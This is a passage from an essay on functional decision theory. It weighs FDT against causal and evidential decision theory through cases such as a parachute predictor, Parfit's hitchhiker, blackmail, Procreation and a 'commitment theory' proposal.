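None of these comparisons involves an agent who learns of the danger, can still escape it, and was less likely to face it because she was prepared not to escape. The following invented case has all three features.

Before a passenger boards a plane, a predictor examines her and forecasts whether she would jump out with a parachute if the engines failed. It is wrong in one forecast out of ten million. If it forecasts that she would stay in her seat, mechanics overhaul the engines so they cannot fail. If it forecasts that she would jump, the mechanics skip the overhaul, and the engines fail on one such flight in a hundred. Jumping would save her life but break her leg, an injury as bad for her as losing $10,000. She values her life at $10 million. She is alone on the plane, she will never fly again, and nobody will find out what she did.

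Before the forecast, the expected costs of her two policies are:

Stay if the engines fail: 0.01 × 10⁻⁷ × $10,000,000 = $0.01

Jump if the engines fail: 0.01 × (1 − 10⁻⁷) × $10,000 ≈ $100

Staying is the better policy by almost $100, about the same advantage that taking Left has in Bomb. Now suppose the engines fail. The parachute is within reach, and she knows that the predictor forecast that she would jump and that she will die if she stays in her seat.

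She should jump according to CDT and EDT, and stay according to FDT and UDT. Nobody blames her for boarding, but that doesn't help her decide what to do now. Most people would surely jump, and they could still agree with everything Vaniver says about passengers on an ordinary plane.

A defender of FDT can reply that a passenger can't jump when the engines fail and still have the safety of someone who would stay. If she jumps, the predictor was right about her, and she was never the kind of passenger for whom it orders an overhaul. This is the same dispute as in Bomb. The defender thinks the passenger is choosing between a policy that costs a cent and one that costs $100, while a critic thinks she is choosing between death and a broken leg, because the mechanics have already skipped the overhaul.

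A commenter on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* offers mutual assured destruction as a real example with a similar structure. Each side's readiness to strike back makes a nuclear attack less likely, but if one side attacks anyway, striking back comes too late to prevent it. The commenter argues that a country which always does what is best in its present situation would not strike back, and takes this as a reason to reject Guaranteed Payoffs. But one can think that the threat is sensible and that carrying it out would be pointless slaughter. The example shows that a good policy can require a terrible act, which both sides of the debate over Bomb already accept.

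Bentham's Bulldog gives his own case, in which everyone in the world falls into a deep sleep and a predictor wakes only the people it expects to painfully cut off a leg thirty years after waking. The predictor is right 99.9 percent of the time. He takes FDT to recommend cutting off the leg when the time comes, and finds this crazy because the sleeper is already awake. But she has had thirty years of life that she would probably have missed if she were someone who would refuse. She might see cutting off her leg as giving something up in return for those years, although nobody receives it. The passenger with the parachute can't see staying in her seat that way, and neither can the agent in Bomb if she takes Left, because their willingness to do these things was supposed to prevent a danger that they now face anyway.

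## If a disposition pays, is it rational to act on it?

A passenger who would stay in her seat if the engines failed is safer because of that readiness, but if the engines do fail, staying kills her. The philosopher Derek Parfit devised a less extreme case, in which a *disposition*, a settled readiness to act in a certain way, benefits the agent although acting on it gains her nothing. An agent is dying in the desert with no money on her. A driver offers her a ride to the city if she will withdraw $1,000 for him when they arrive. He can't make her pay then, but he detects lies with 99 percent accuracy. Yudkowsky and Soares set the cost of dying at $1,000,000.

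Suppose she knows what she would do in the city, so she can honestly promise to pay only if she really would. Before she meets the driver, the expected costs of the two dispositions are:

Pay: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990

Refuse: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

Agents disposed to pay do better than those disposed to refuse, by $979,010 on average. Once an agent is in the city, though, paying costs her $1,000 and gets her nothing. A CDT agent therefore refuses. So does an EDT agent, who already knows she was rescued and would learn from paying only that she had lost $1,000. Neither can honestly promise to pay, so the driver leaves 99 in 100 of them behind. FDT agents do pay, and the driver rescues 99 in 100 of them.

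Yudkowsky and Soares call this problem precisely equivalent to the transparent Newcomb problem, and the arithmetic supports this. Adding $1,001,000 to every outcome changes the two expectations to $990,010 and $11,000, which match those of the one-boxer and the two-boxer in the transparent Newcomb problem. Yet many people who would take both transparent boxes think the hitchhiker should pay. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that the vivid image of dying in the desert, or the thought of betraying a rescuer, sways these people, and put little trust in intuitions that depend so much on framing.

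But betrayal may be more than a difference in framing, because somebody who cares about keeping her word has a reason to pay that isn't counted in the dollar amounts. If the driver were a machine that shredded the money, paying would seem much more like leaving $1,000 behind in a transparent box.

The case also depends on the agent knowing whether she will pay. The driver detects lies, and a CDT agent who sincerely but wrongly expected to pay would not be lying, so she would reach the city and keep her money.

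### From the disposition to the act

FDT's defenders hold that paying is rational because the disposition to pay is rational. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if it is rational to commit oneself to paying, it is also rational to behave predictably as if one had. Commitments take foresight and sometimes money, and an FDT agent gets their benefits without making them. The idea is older than FDT. Schwarz notes in *On Functional Decision Theory* that FDT closely resembles Justin Fisher's disposition-based decision theory and a proposal in David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement*.

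Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, questions whether an act is rational to choose just because it is rational to commit to it. By committing, he means turning one's future self into an automaton that will carry out the plan. A hitchhiker who had done this would pay in the city without deciding to, because she would no longer be weighing anything. So it can be rational to bind oneself, and a rational agent may end up paying as a result, even if nobody could rationally choose to pay.

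A defender of FDT can answer that the driver doesn't care about this difference, because he rescues anyone he expects to pay. An FDT agent's deliberation reliably ends in paying, which is all the binding was meant to ensure. This shows that deliberating as FDT recommends is useful, but Schwarz already accepts that irrational habits can be useful.

### A good disposition and a bad act

Schwarz regards it as standard lore in decision theory that an agent is sometimes better off being irrational. MacAskill develops this idea in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. We can evaluate acts, characters, rules and ways of making decisions, and he calls each of these an "evaluative focal point". He also distinguishes a *criterion of rightness*, which determines what counts as success, from a *decision procedure*, which is what someone should follow. The criterion for winning at chess is checkmate,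 but a player does better by following rules of thumb, such as not bringing her queen out too early, than by thinking only about checkmate.

MacAskill's proposal, *global CDT*, is to apply CDT to every focal point, evaluating characters and rules as well as acts by their causal effects. Before the hitchhiker meets the driver, a readiness to pay is her best disposition, by $979,010. Once she is in the city, refusing to pay is her best act, by $1,000. A hitchhiker with the best disposition therefore performs the wrong act. MacAskill doesn't find this contradictory, because one verdict is about her disposition and the other is about her act.

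However, no hitchhiker can follow both verdicts, because one who is disposed to pay will pay. Global CDT also doesn't advise her to keep that disposition once she reaches the city. Unless she expects to need another ride, the best disposition to have there is to refuse.

Demski thinks MacAskill has conceded more than he realizes, because "the output of the agent's algorithm, given these inputs" can also be a focal point. If changing that output also changes what a predictor running the same algorithm does, then global CDT itself favours the output "Left" in Bomb and, by the same reasoning, the output "pay" in the desert. MacAskill can accept this and still say that an agent in the city is choosing an act. The two sides would then agree about which acts and which outputs have the best effects, but disagree about whether she should choose by evaluating the act or the output.

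Schwarz suggests another way to get the hitchhiker out of the desert, by changing what she wants. If breaking her word would feel worse to her than losing $1,000, CDT recommends paying, so she can promise honestly. He says that to design a successful agent for a world like ours, he would build a CDT agent who cares what happens to others. That agent would still take both boxes in the transparent Newcomb problem, but he thinks such situations practically never arise.

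A commenter objects that Schwarz's suggestion mixes goals with strategies and leaves no standard for comparing decision theories. The suggestion seems a perfectly good way to build agents, but it leaves open what a hitchhiker should do if she cares only about her life and her money.

### Who gets the most utility?

Yudkowsky and Soares argue for FDT mainly by pointing to its results. They write that everyone should be glad to hear that a beloved daughter follows FDT, because FDT agents get more of what they want. Both would find it strange if parents had to hide the correct theory from their children.

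MacAskill replies that what he would want for his daughter depends on the world she lives in. If people burned FDT agents at the stake, he would want her to follow any other theory. He adds that the best procedure for a real person would be a collection of rules of thumb, since nobody's brain could do the calculations for CDT, EDT or FDT at every moment. He also finds about six standards of success in Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, including the average over repeated trials, what theories achieve "in practice" and how an agent fares in worlds she isn't in.

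The choice of standard matters a great deal. Topper's *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* contains a version of the smoking problem that is useful to compare with the hitchhiker. Smoking doesn't cause cancer, but 75 percent of smokers have a gene that promotes cancer, compared with 10 percent of non-smokers. Cancer develops in 80 percent of people with the gene and 20 percent of those without it. Cancer lowers utility by 100, and smoking raises it by 5. Smokers have an average utility of −60, and non-smokers −26.

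| Measure | Hitchhiker | Smoking |
|---|---|---|
| Average over everyone who is disposed to act that way | Paying is ahead by $979,010 | Refraining is ahead by 34 |
| Expectation by the prior, with the chance of the gene held fixed | Paying is ahead by $979,010 | Smoking is ahead by 5 |
| Results among people in the same situation | Refusing is ahead by $1,000 | Smoking is ahead by 5 |

In these problems, people are in the same situation if they have all reached the city, or if they all have the gene or all lack it. CDT's advice, to refuse to pay and to smoke, does best when we compare people in the same situation. FDT's advice, to pay and to smoke, does best in both problems only when we compare prior expectations. Paying and not smoking do best on the simple average, and an updateless version of EDT would recommend both.

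MacAskill and Bentham's Bulldog both accuse FDT's defenders of begging the question in this way. Bentham's Bulldog imagines each camp announcing that its theory gets the most of the kind of utility that theory counts. The table supports the charge, because we can't say which agents do best until we decide whether to count the hitchhikers who never reached the city and whether to hold the gene fixed.

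Still, the prior expectation has some merit, because an engineer deciding which agent to build would use it. By building an agent who pays, she causes drivers to rescue it, but she can't protect an agent from cancer by building it to refrain. One commenter on MacAskill's essay even defines the right act under FDT as whatever an agent would do if CDT had recommended building that agent for the problem. This definition makes FDT look much less strange, but it doesn't explain why a hitchhiker who has already reached the city, and isn't building anything, should choose as the engineer would.

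### "Why aren't you rich?"

One-boxers have long asked two-boxers why they aren't rich if they are so rational. Two-boxers answer that the problem punishes rational behaviour. Yudkowsky and Soares attribute this reply to Gibbard and Harper (1978) and David Lewis (1981). On this view, one-boxers are rich because the predictor put $1 million in front of them. Two-boxers never had $1 million to take, and anyone who did would have been $1,000 richer for taking both boxes.

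Yudkowsky and Soares show when this is a good answer by inventing "alphabetical decision theory", which recommends whichever act comes first in the alphabet. Its followers would get rich if a predictor rewarded only them, but we know from most other problems that the theory is bad. They think EDT also gives bad advice elsewhere, in the smoking lesion problem. But a two-boxer arguing against FDT can't simply assume that one-boxing is irrational, because that is the point in dispute. This seems fair, but a one-boxer can't assume that getting rich shows one-boxing is rational, either.

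The answer also fails to cover every case in which a CDT agent does badly. Suppose the man whom Death is pursuing can pay $1 for a truly random coin, which even Death can't predict. If he lets the coin decide between Damascus and Aleppo, he has a 50 percent chance of keeping a life worth $1,000,000 to him. A CDT agent turns this down, because CDT's formula values his best option as if he already had at least an even chance of escaping without the coin. Schwarz says most causal theorists deny that CDT gets such cases wrong. But Death isn't rewarding anybody for being irrational here, so they need some other explanation of the loss. (An EDT agent would buy the coin, so this is an argument against CDT and not for FDT in particular.)

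### Fair problems

Yudkowsky and Soares limit their claim that FDT does at least as well as its rivals to *fair* problems, where the outcome depends only on the agent's behaviour in the problem at hand. A predictor who rewards followers of alphabetical decision theory is unfair because the reward depends on how people decide. In their view, Newcomb's predictor is fair because she responds only to what people do, and anyone can get the million by predictably taking one box.

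An example from Yudkowsky and Soares shows why fairness is hard to define precisely. Somebody keeps a copy of an FDT agent and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. The FDT agent always loses, while a CDT agent may win. The punishment depends only on behaviour, but the game still seems unfair. Yudkowsky and Soares would rather compare the FDT agent's result with that of a CDT agent who has to act differently from a copy of *himself*, but they have no general method for finding such counterparts.

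Schwarz asks what "depends" means in the definition of a fair problem. If it means evidential dependence, EDT will often do better than FDT. If it means causal dependence, a two-boxer will say that Newcomb's problem is unfair, because the agent's winnings also depend on what is in the opaque box, which she can't control. He concludes that FDT does best only on a peculiar reading of "depends" that suits it.

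He also offers a problem called Newcomb's Revenge. The boxes look the same, but a demon has put the million in the opaque box only if the agent would take both boxes in the original Newcomb's problem. Everyone should take both boxes in Newcomb's Revenge. If the demon makes no mistakes, people who would one-box in the original leave with $1,000, and people who would two-box leave with $1,001,000. If the demon is right 99 percent of the time, the expected payoffs are $11,000 and $991,000. A disposition to one-box therefore has an expected cost of $980,000 in Newcomb's Revenge and an expected gain of $979,000 in the original, so whether it pays depends on which problem is more likely.

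Yudkowsky and Soares would call Newcomb's Revenge unfair because it pays people for their behaviour in a different problem. Under Demski's game trees, it is fair. An agent's strategy includes what she would do in Newcomb's problem, so a tree can include a demon who responds to that. If a UDT agent expected to meet this demon more often than the original predictor, she would two-box in Newcomb's problem. Judged by her prior, Newcomb's Revenge therefore doesn't defeat UDT, but it shows that one-boxing isn't always the disposition that pays.

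One of Schwarz's readers argues that the original is much more common in everyday life, because people constantly judge one another's character and reward those they can trust. Yudkowsky and Soares also think such problems are common. In one of their examples, ten people can each spend $1,000 to vote, and each gets $1,000,000 only if all ten vote. If they all follow CDT and know it, they may well all choose not to vote, whereas ten FDT agents will vote. Schwarz suspects that these problems seem common only because we assume that people care only about money, pleasure or avoiding prison. Real people also care about their integrity, their reputation and each other.

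### Would each theory choose itself?

Demski thinks the charge that FDT wins by its own measure misses an asymmetry. If CDT and EDT agents could choose a decision procedure for later problems, they would often choose FDT by their own standards, while an FDT agent would keep FDT. In the hitchhiker problem, a CDT agent who hasn't yet gone into the desert would pay up to $979,010 to become someone who pays the driver. An FDT agent in the city doesn't want to become someone who refuses, because she imagines such a person would still be in the desert.

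A CDT agent wouldn't choose FDT itself, though. Suppose that Newcomb's predictor scans her at noon. At eleven, becoming a one-boxer would raise her expected winnings by $979,000. At one o'clock, it would only cost her $1,000, because the scan is over. She would therefore choose a procedure that takes one box if the scan happens after she adopts it and both boxes if the scan happened before. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly describe CDT's advice as abandoning CDT for future problems but continuing to use it for any that have already begun. FDT recommends taking one box no matter when the scan took place.

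They consider it a serious fault for a theory to recommend its own replacement. They report that the causal theorists Simon Burgess and James Joyce accept that a rational agent may be inconsistent over time in this way. Global CDT makes this easier to accept, since changing one's decision procedure is an act with its own effects. Recommending that change is no stranger than recommending that a chess player stop thinking about checkmate.

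FDT doesn't always recommend itself, either. If a mind reader announced that tomorrow she would give $1,000,000 to everyone who followed EDT, an FDT agent should switch to EDT if it could. Yudkowsky and Soares claim only that FDT is stable in fair problems, so the argument from stability relies on a notion of fairness they couldn't define. Stability is also easy to achieve, since any theory with the rule "never change your decision procedure" would be stable, whatever else it recommended.

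Demski's argument shows that a CDT agent who could rewrite herself wouldn't remain an ordinary CDT agent for long. But to conclude from this that paying in the city is rational, he relies on a principle that is false under global CDT, namely that the best procedures should follow the best policies and the best policies should take the best acts.

### Competition between theories

Topper argues that all three theories are attempts to maximize expected utility, so we should use whichever does it most effectively. Topper's study tests FDT in direct competition with other theories in an evolutionary environment, and also reports that FDT performs well in classical games. Topper concludes that FDT's potential for superiority is robust.

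The study's prisoner's dilemma shows how much such a contest depends on its assumptions. Two players who cooperate get 7 each, and two who defect get 4 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 10 and the other gets 1. Two FDT agents cooperate when they know they share a decision function. An FDT agent defects against a CDT agent, which always defects.

Suppose players with these rules meet at random and the more successful kind multiplies. If a fraction x of the population follows FDT, an FDT agent averages

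7x + 4(1 − x) = 4 + 3x,

while a CDT agent averages 4. FDT agents are ahead however few of them there are, so they take over. We can work this out before running any simulation, because the rules let FDT agents recognize one another and never let anyone exploit them.

EDT agents also cooperate with their own copies, so they would have the same advantage. If FDT and EDT agents defected against each other, the more numerous kind would win, so winning would not show which theory was better.

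A mimic is an agent who defects but whom FDT agents mistake for one of themselves. In a population of FDT agents and mimics, a mimic always averages 3 more than an FDT agent, so mimics take over. If FDT agents detect a mimic with probability d and then defect, a rare mimic averages 10 − 6d, which is less than the FDT agents' average of 7 only if d is above one half. FDT agents therefore need to be fairly good at recognizing their own kind, just as the hitchhiker needs a driver who is better than chance.

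Schwarz's caring CDT agent also has trouble with these payoffs. If she values the other player's payoff as much as her own, she cooperates with everybody, and selfish players always average 3 more than she does. Her concern for others can spread only if it is selective. But even if FDT clearly won, that would only show that its followers have an advantageous disposition, and Schwarz already accepts that such a disposition could evolve.

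### Paying a blackmailer

Following through looks sensible in the hitchhiker case, partly because the hitchhiker has a rescuer to thank. FDT's critics prefer cases in which following through looks terrible.

In one that Yudkowsky and Soares discuss themselves, a blackmailer has a secret that would cost both her and the agent $1,000,000 if it came out. She starts a program that will publish it unless the agent sends her $1,000, but only if she predicts that he will pay. CDT and EDT agents pay, so they attract blackmail. An FDT agent refuses even with the letter in his hand, as long as the blackmailer threatens people who would refuse less than 0.1 percent of the time. Above that rate, refusing costs more than $1,000 on average and he pays. (Yudkowsky and Soares say he would pay at an error rate of 0.011 percent, but they probably meant 0.11 percent.)

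Schwarz reduces the demand to $1 and thinks it would be insane not to pay. He stipulates that nobody will ever blackmail the agent again, so refusing can't deter anyone. A reader objected that an FDT agent does pay if the demand is small enough, which is true for any given error rate. If exposure costs $1,000,000, the agent refuses to pay $1 only if the blackmailer wrongly threatens fewer than one in a million of those who would refuse. But Schwarz can always suppose a blackmailer that reliable. He grants that FDT agents rarely receive blackmail letters, but says this doesn't matter to someone who has received one.

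### Procreation

In Schwarz's case Procreation, a man is deciding whether to have a child. He knows that a child would make his life miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he might well never have existed, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all. FDT therefore recommends having the child.

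Suppose a good life is worth 100, a miserable one 60 and never existing 0. Let d be the probability that his father's choice depended on the same function as his own choice does. Under FDT, having the child is worth 60 and not having it is worth (1 − d) × 100, so FDT recommends having the child, and therefore a miserable life, if d is above 0.4. A CDT agent with the same father has no child and gets a life worth 100.

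Several readers replied that the case is impossible. If the father's situation was the same, his existence depended on *his* father's choice, and so on back to some first ancestor who had no such reason to have children. If the father's existence didn't depend on an earlier choice, he faced a different problem, and FDT would have told him not to have a child. Schwarz answered that the man only has *reason to believe* that his father faced the same choice. This avoids the contradiction, but the belief is harder to hold once he considers the regress, and FDT's advice changes if d falls below 0.4.

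Two brothers with the same FDT-following father both exist, whichever theory each follows. This answers another reader's complaint that the case is easier for CDT agents because only an FDT agent risks never existing. Unlike the driver in the desert, who examined the hitchhiker, the father never examined his son, so the son's disposition has never benefited him. FDT still requires the son to choose as if he were also settling his father's choice. If the case is possible at all, it counts against FDT even for people who think that a beneficial disposition makes the act rational.

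### Thirty years later

In Bentham's Bulldog's case of the sleeper who must later decide whether to cut off her leg, her disposition does benefit her, because the predictor examined her in particular before waking her. Let W be the value of her waking life and C the harm of losing the leg. If the predictor is right 99.9 percent of the time, the policy of cutting has an expected value of 0.999 × (W − C) and the policy of refusing has an expected value of 0.001 × W, so cutting is better if C is less than about 99.9 percent of W. Under FDT, she should therefore cut off the leg even if losing it destroyed nearly all the value of her waking life.

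This is the hitchhiker's problem with a greater loss and no rescuer to feel grateful to. Someone who would pay the driver out of gratitude, or because she had promised, can consistently refuse to cut off her leg, but someone who would pay because payers get rescued cannot. A defender of FDT has to endorse cutting off the leg as well as paying the $1,000, and probably fewer people will agree about the leg.

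These cases make it hard to cite the hitchhiker as evidence that FDT matches common sense. They don't refute FDT for someone who already accepts its reasoning, and Schwarz admits that neither side can prove its judgement about blackmail from neutral premises.

### Commitment theory

In July 2026, a forum writer proposed a way to settle the dispute over FDT. Decision theorists agree that it can be rational to bind oneself in advance, so the writer suggested that perhaps FDT's defenders have been studying commitment all along and should call their subject "commitment theory". It starts from one resolution, the "great commitment", to always do whatever it would have been good to commit to beforehand. Decision theory would then study which choices are rational, while commitment theory would study how to make one's future self choose irrationally when that is beneficial.

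The writer concedes a good deal to MacAskill and Schwarz. A hitchhiker who has made the great commitment pays in the city while agreeing that paying is irrational, and she doesn't need to think she is changing the past. But the proposal keeps FDT's practical advice, including taking Left in Bomb. The writer compares the commitment to deciding at night to get up early, and considers whether anyone could keep it with her life at stake a question for psychology. He doesn't regard the proposal as the full truth, because he thinks some metaphysical questions are unavoidable, but he hopes it will make FDT's advice easier to understand.

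The forum writer's proposal resembles global CDT, since both recommend being a person who pays but call the payment irrational. MacAskill would evaluate many dispositions separately, while the forum writer wants one rule that covers them all. He considers it a tautology that everyone should adopt this rule. That may be true if the rule takes every possible problem into account, but such a rule doesn't automatically favour one-boxing, as Newcomb's Revenge shows. The rule also doesn't settle which predictions depend on the agent. The writer treats that as a separate question, so an agent facing her twin or the nationality predictor still needs a theory of dependence.

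A further difficulty is that the causal case for committing oneself applies only to predictions made after the commitment. The writer replies that hardly anyone has been predicting us closely enough for earlier predictions to matter. That is surely true in ordinary life, but not in some of the disputed cases. The son in Procreation couldn't have committed himself to anything before his father chose, so commitment theory gives him no obvious reason to have a child, whereas FDT gives him one.

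The two also differ over a hitchhiker who never made the commitment. Suppose the driver wrongly takes her for someone who will pay, and she first hears of the great commitment at the cash machine. Making it now might help her with future drivers. If she will never need another ride, it can only cost her $1,000, but under FDT she should pay anyway.
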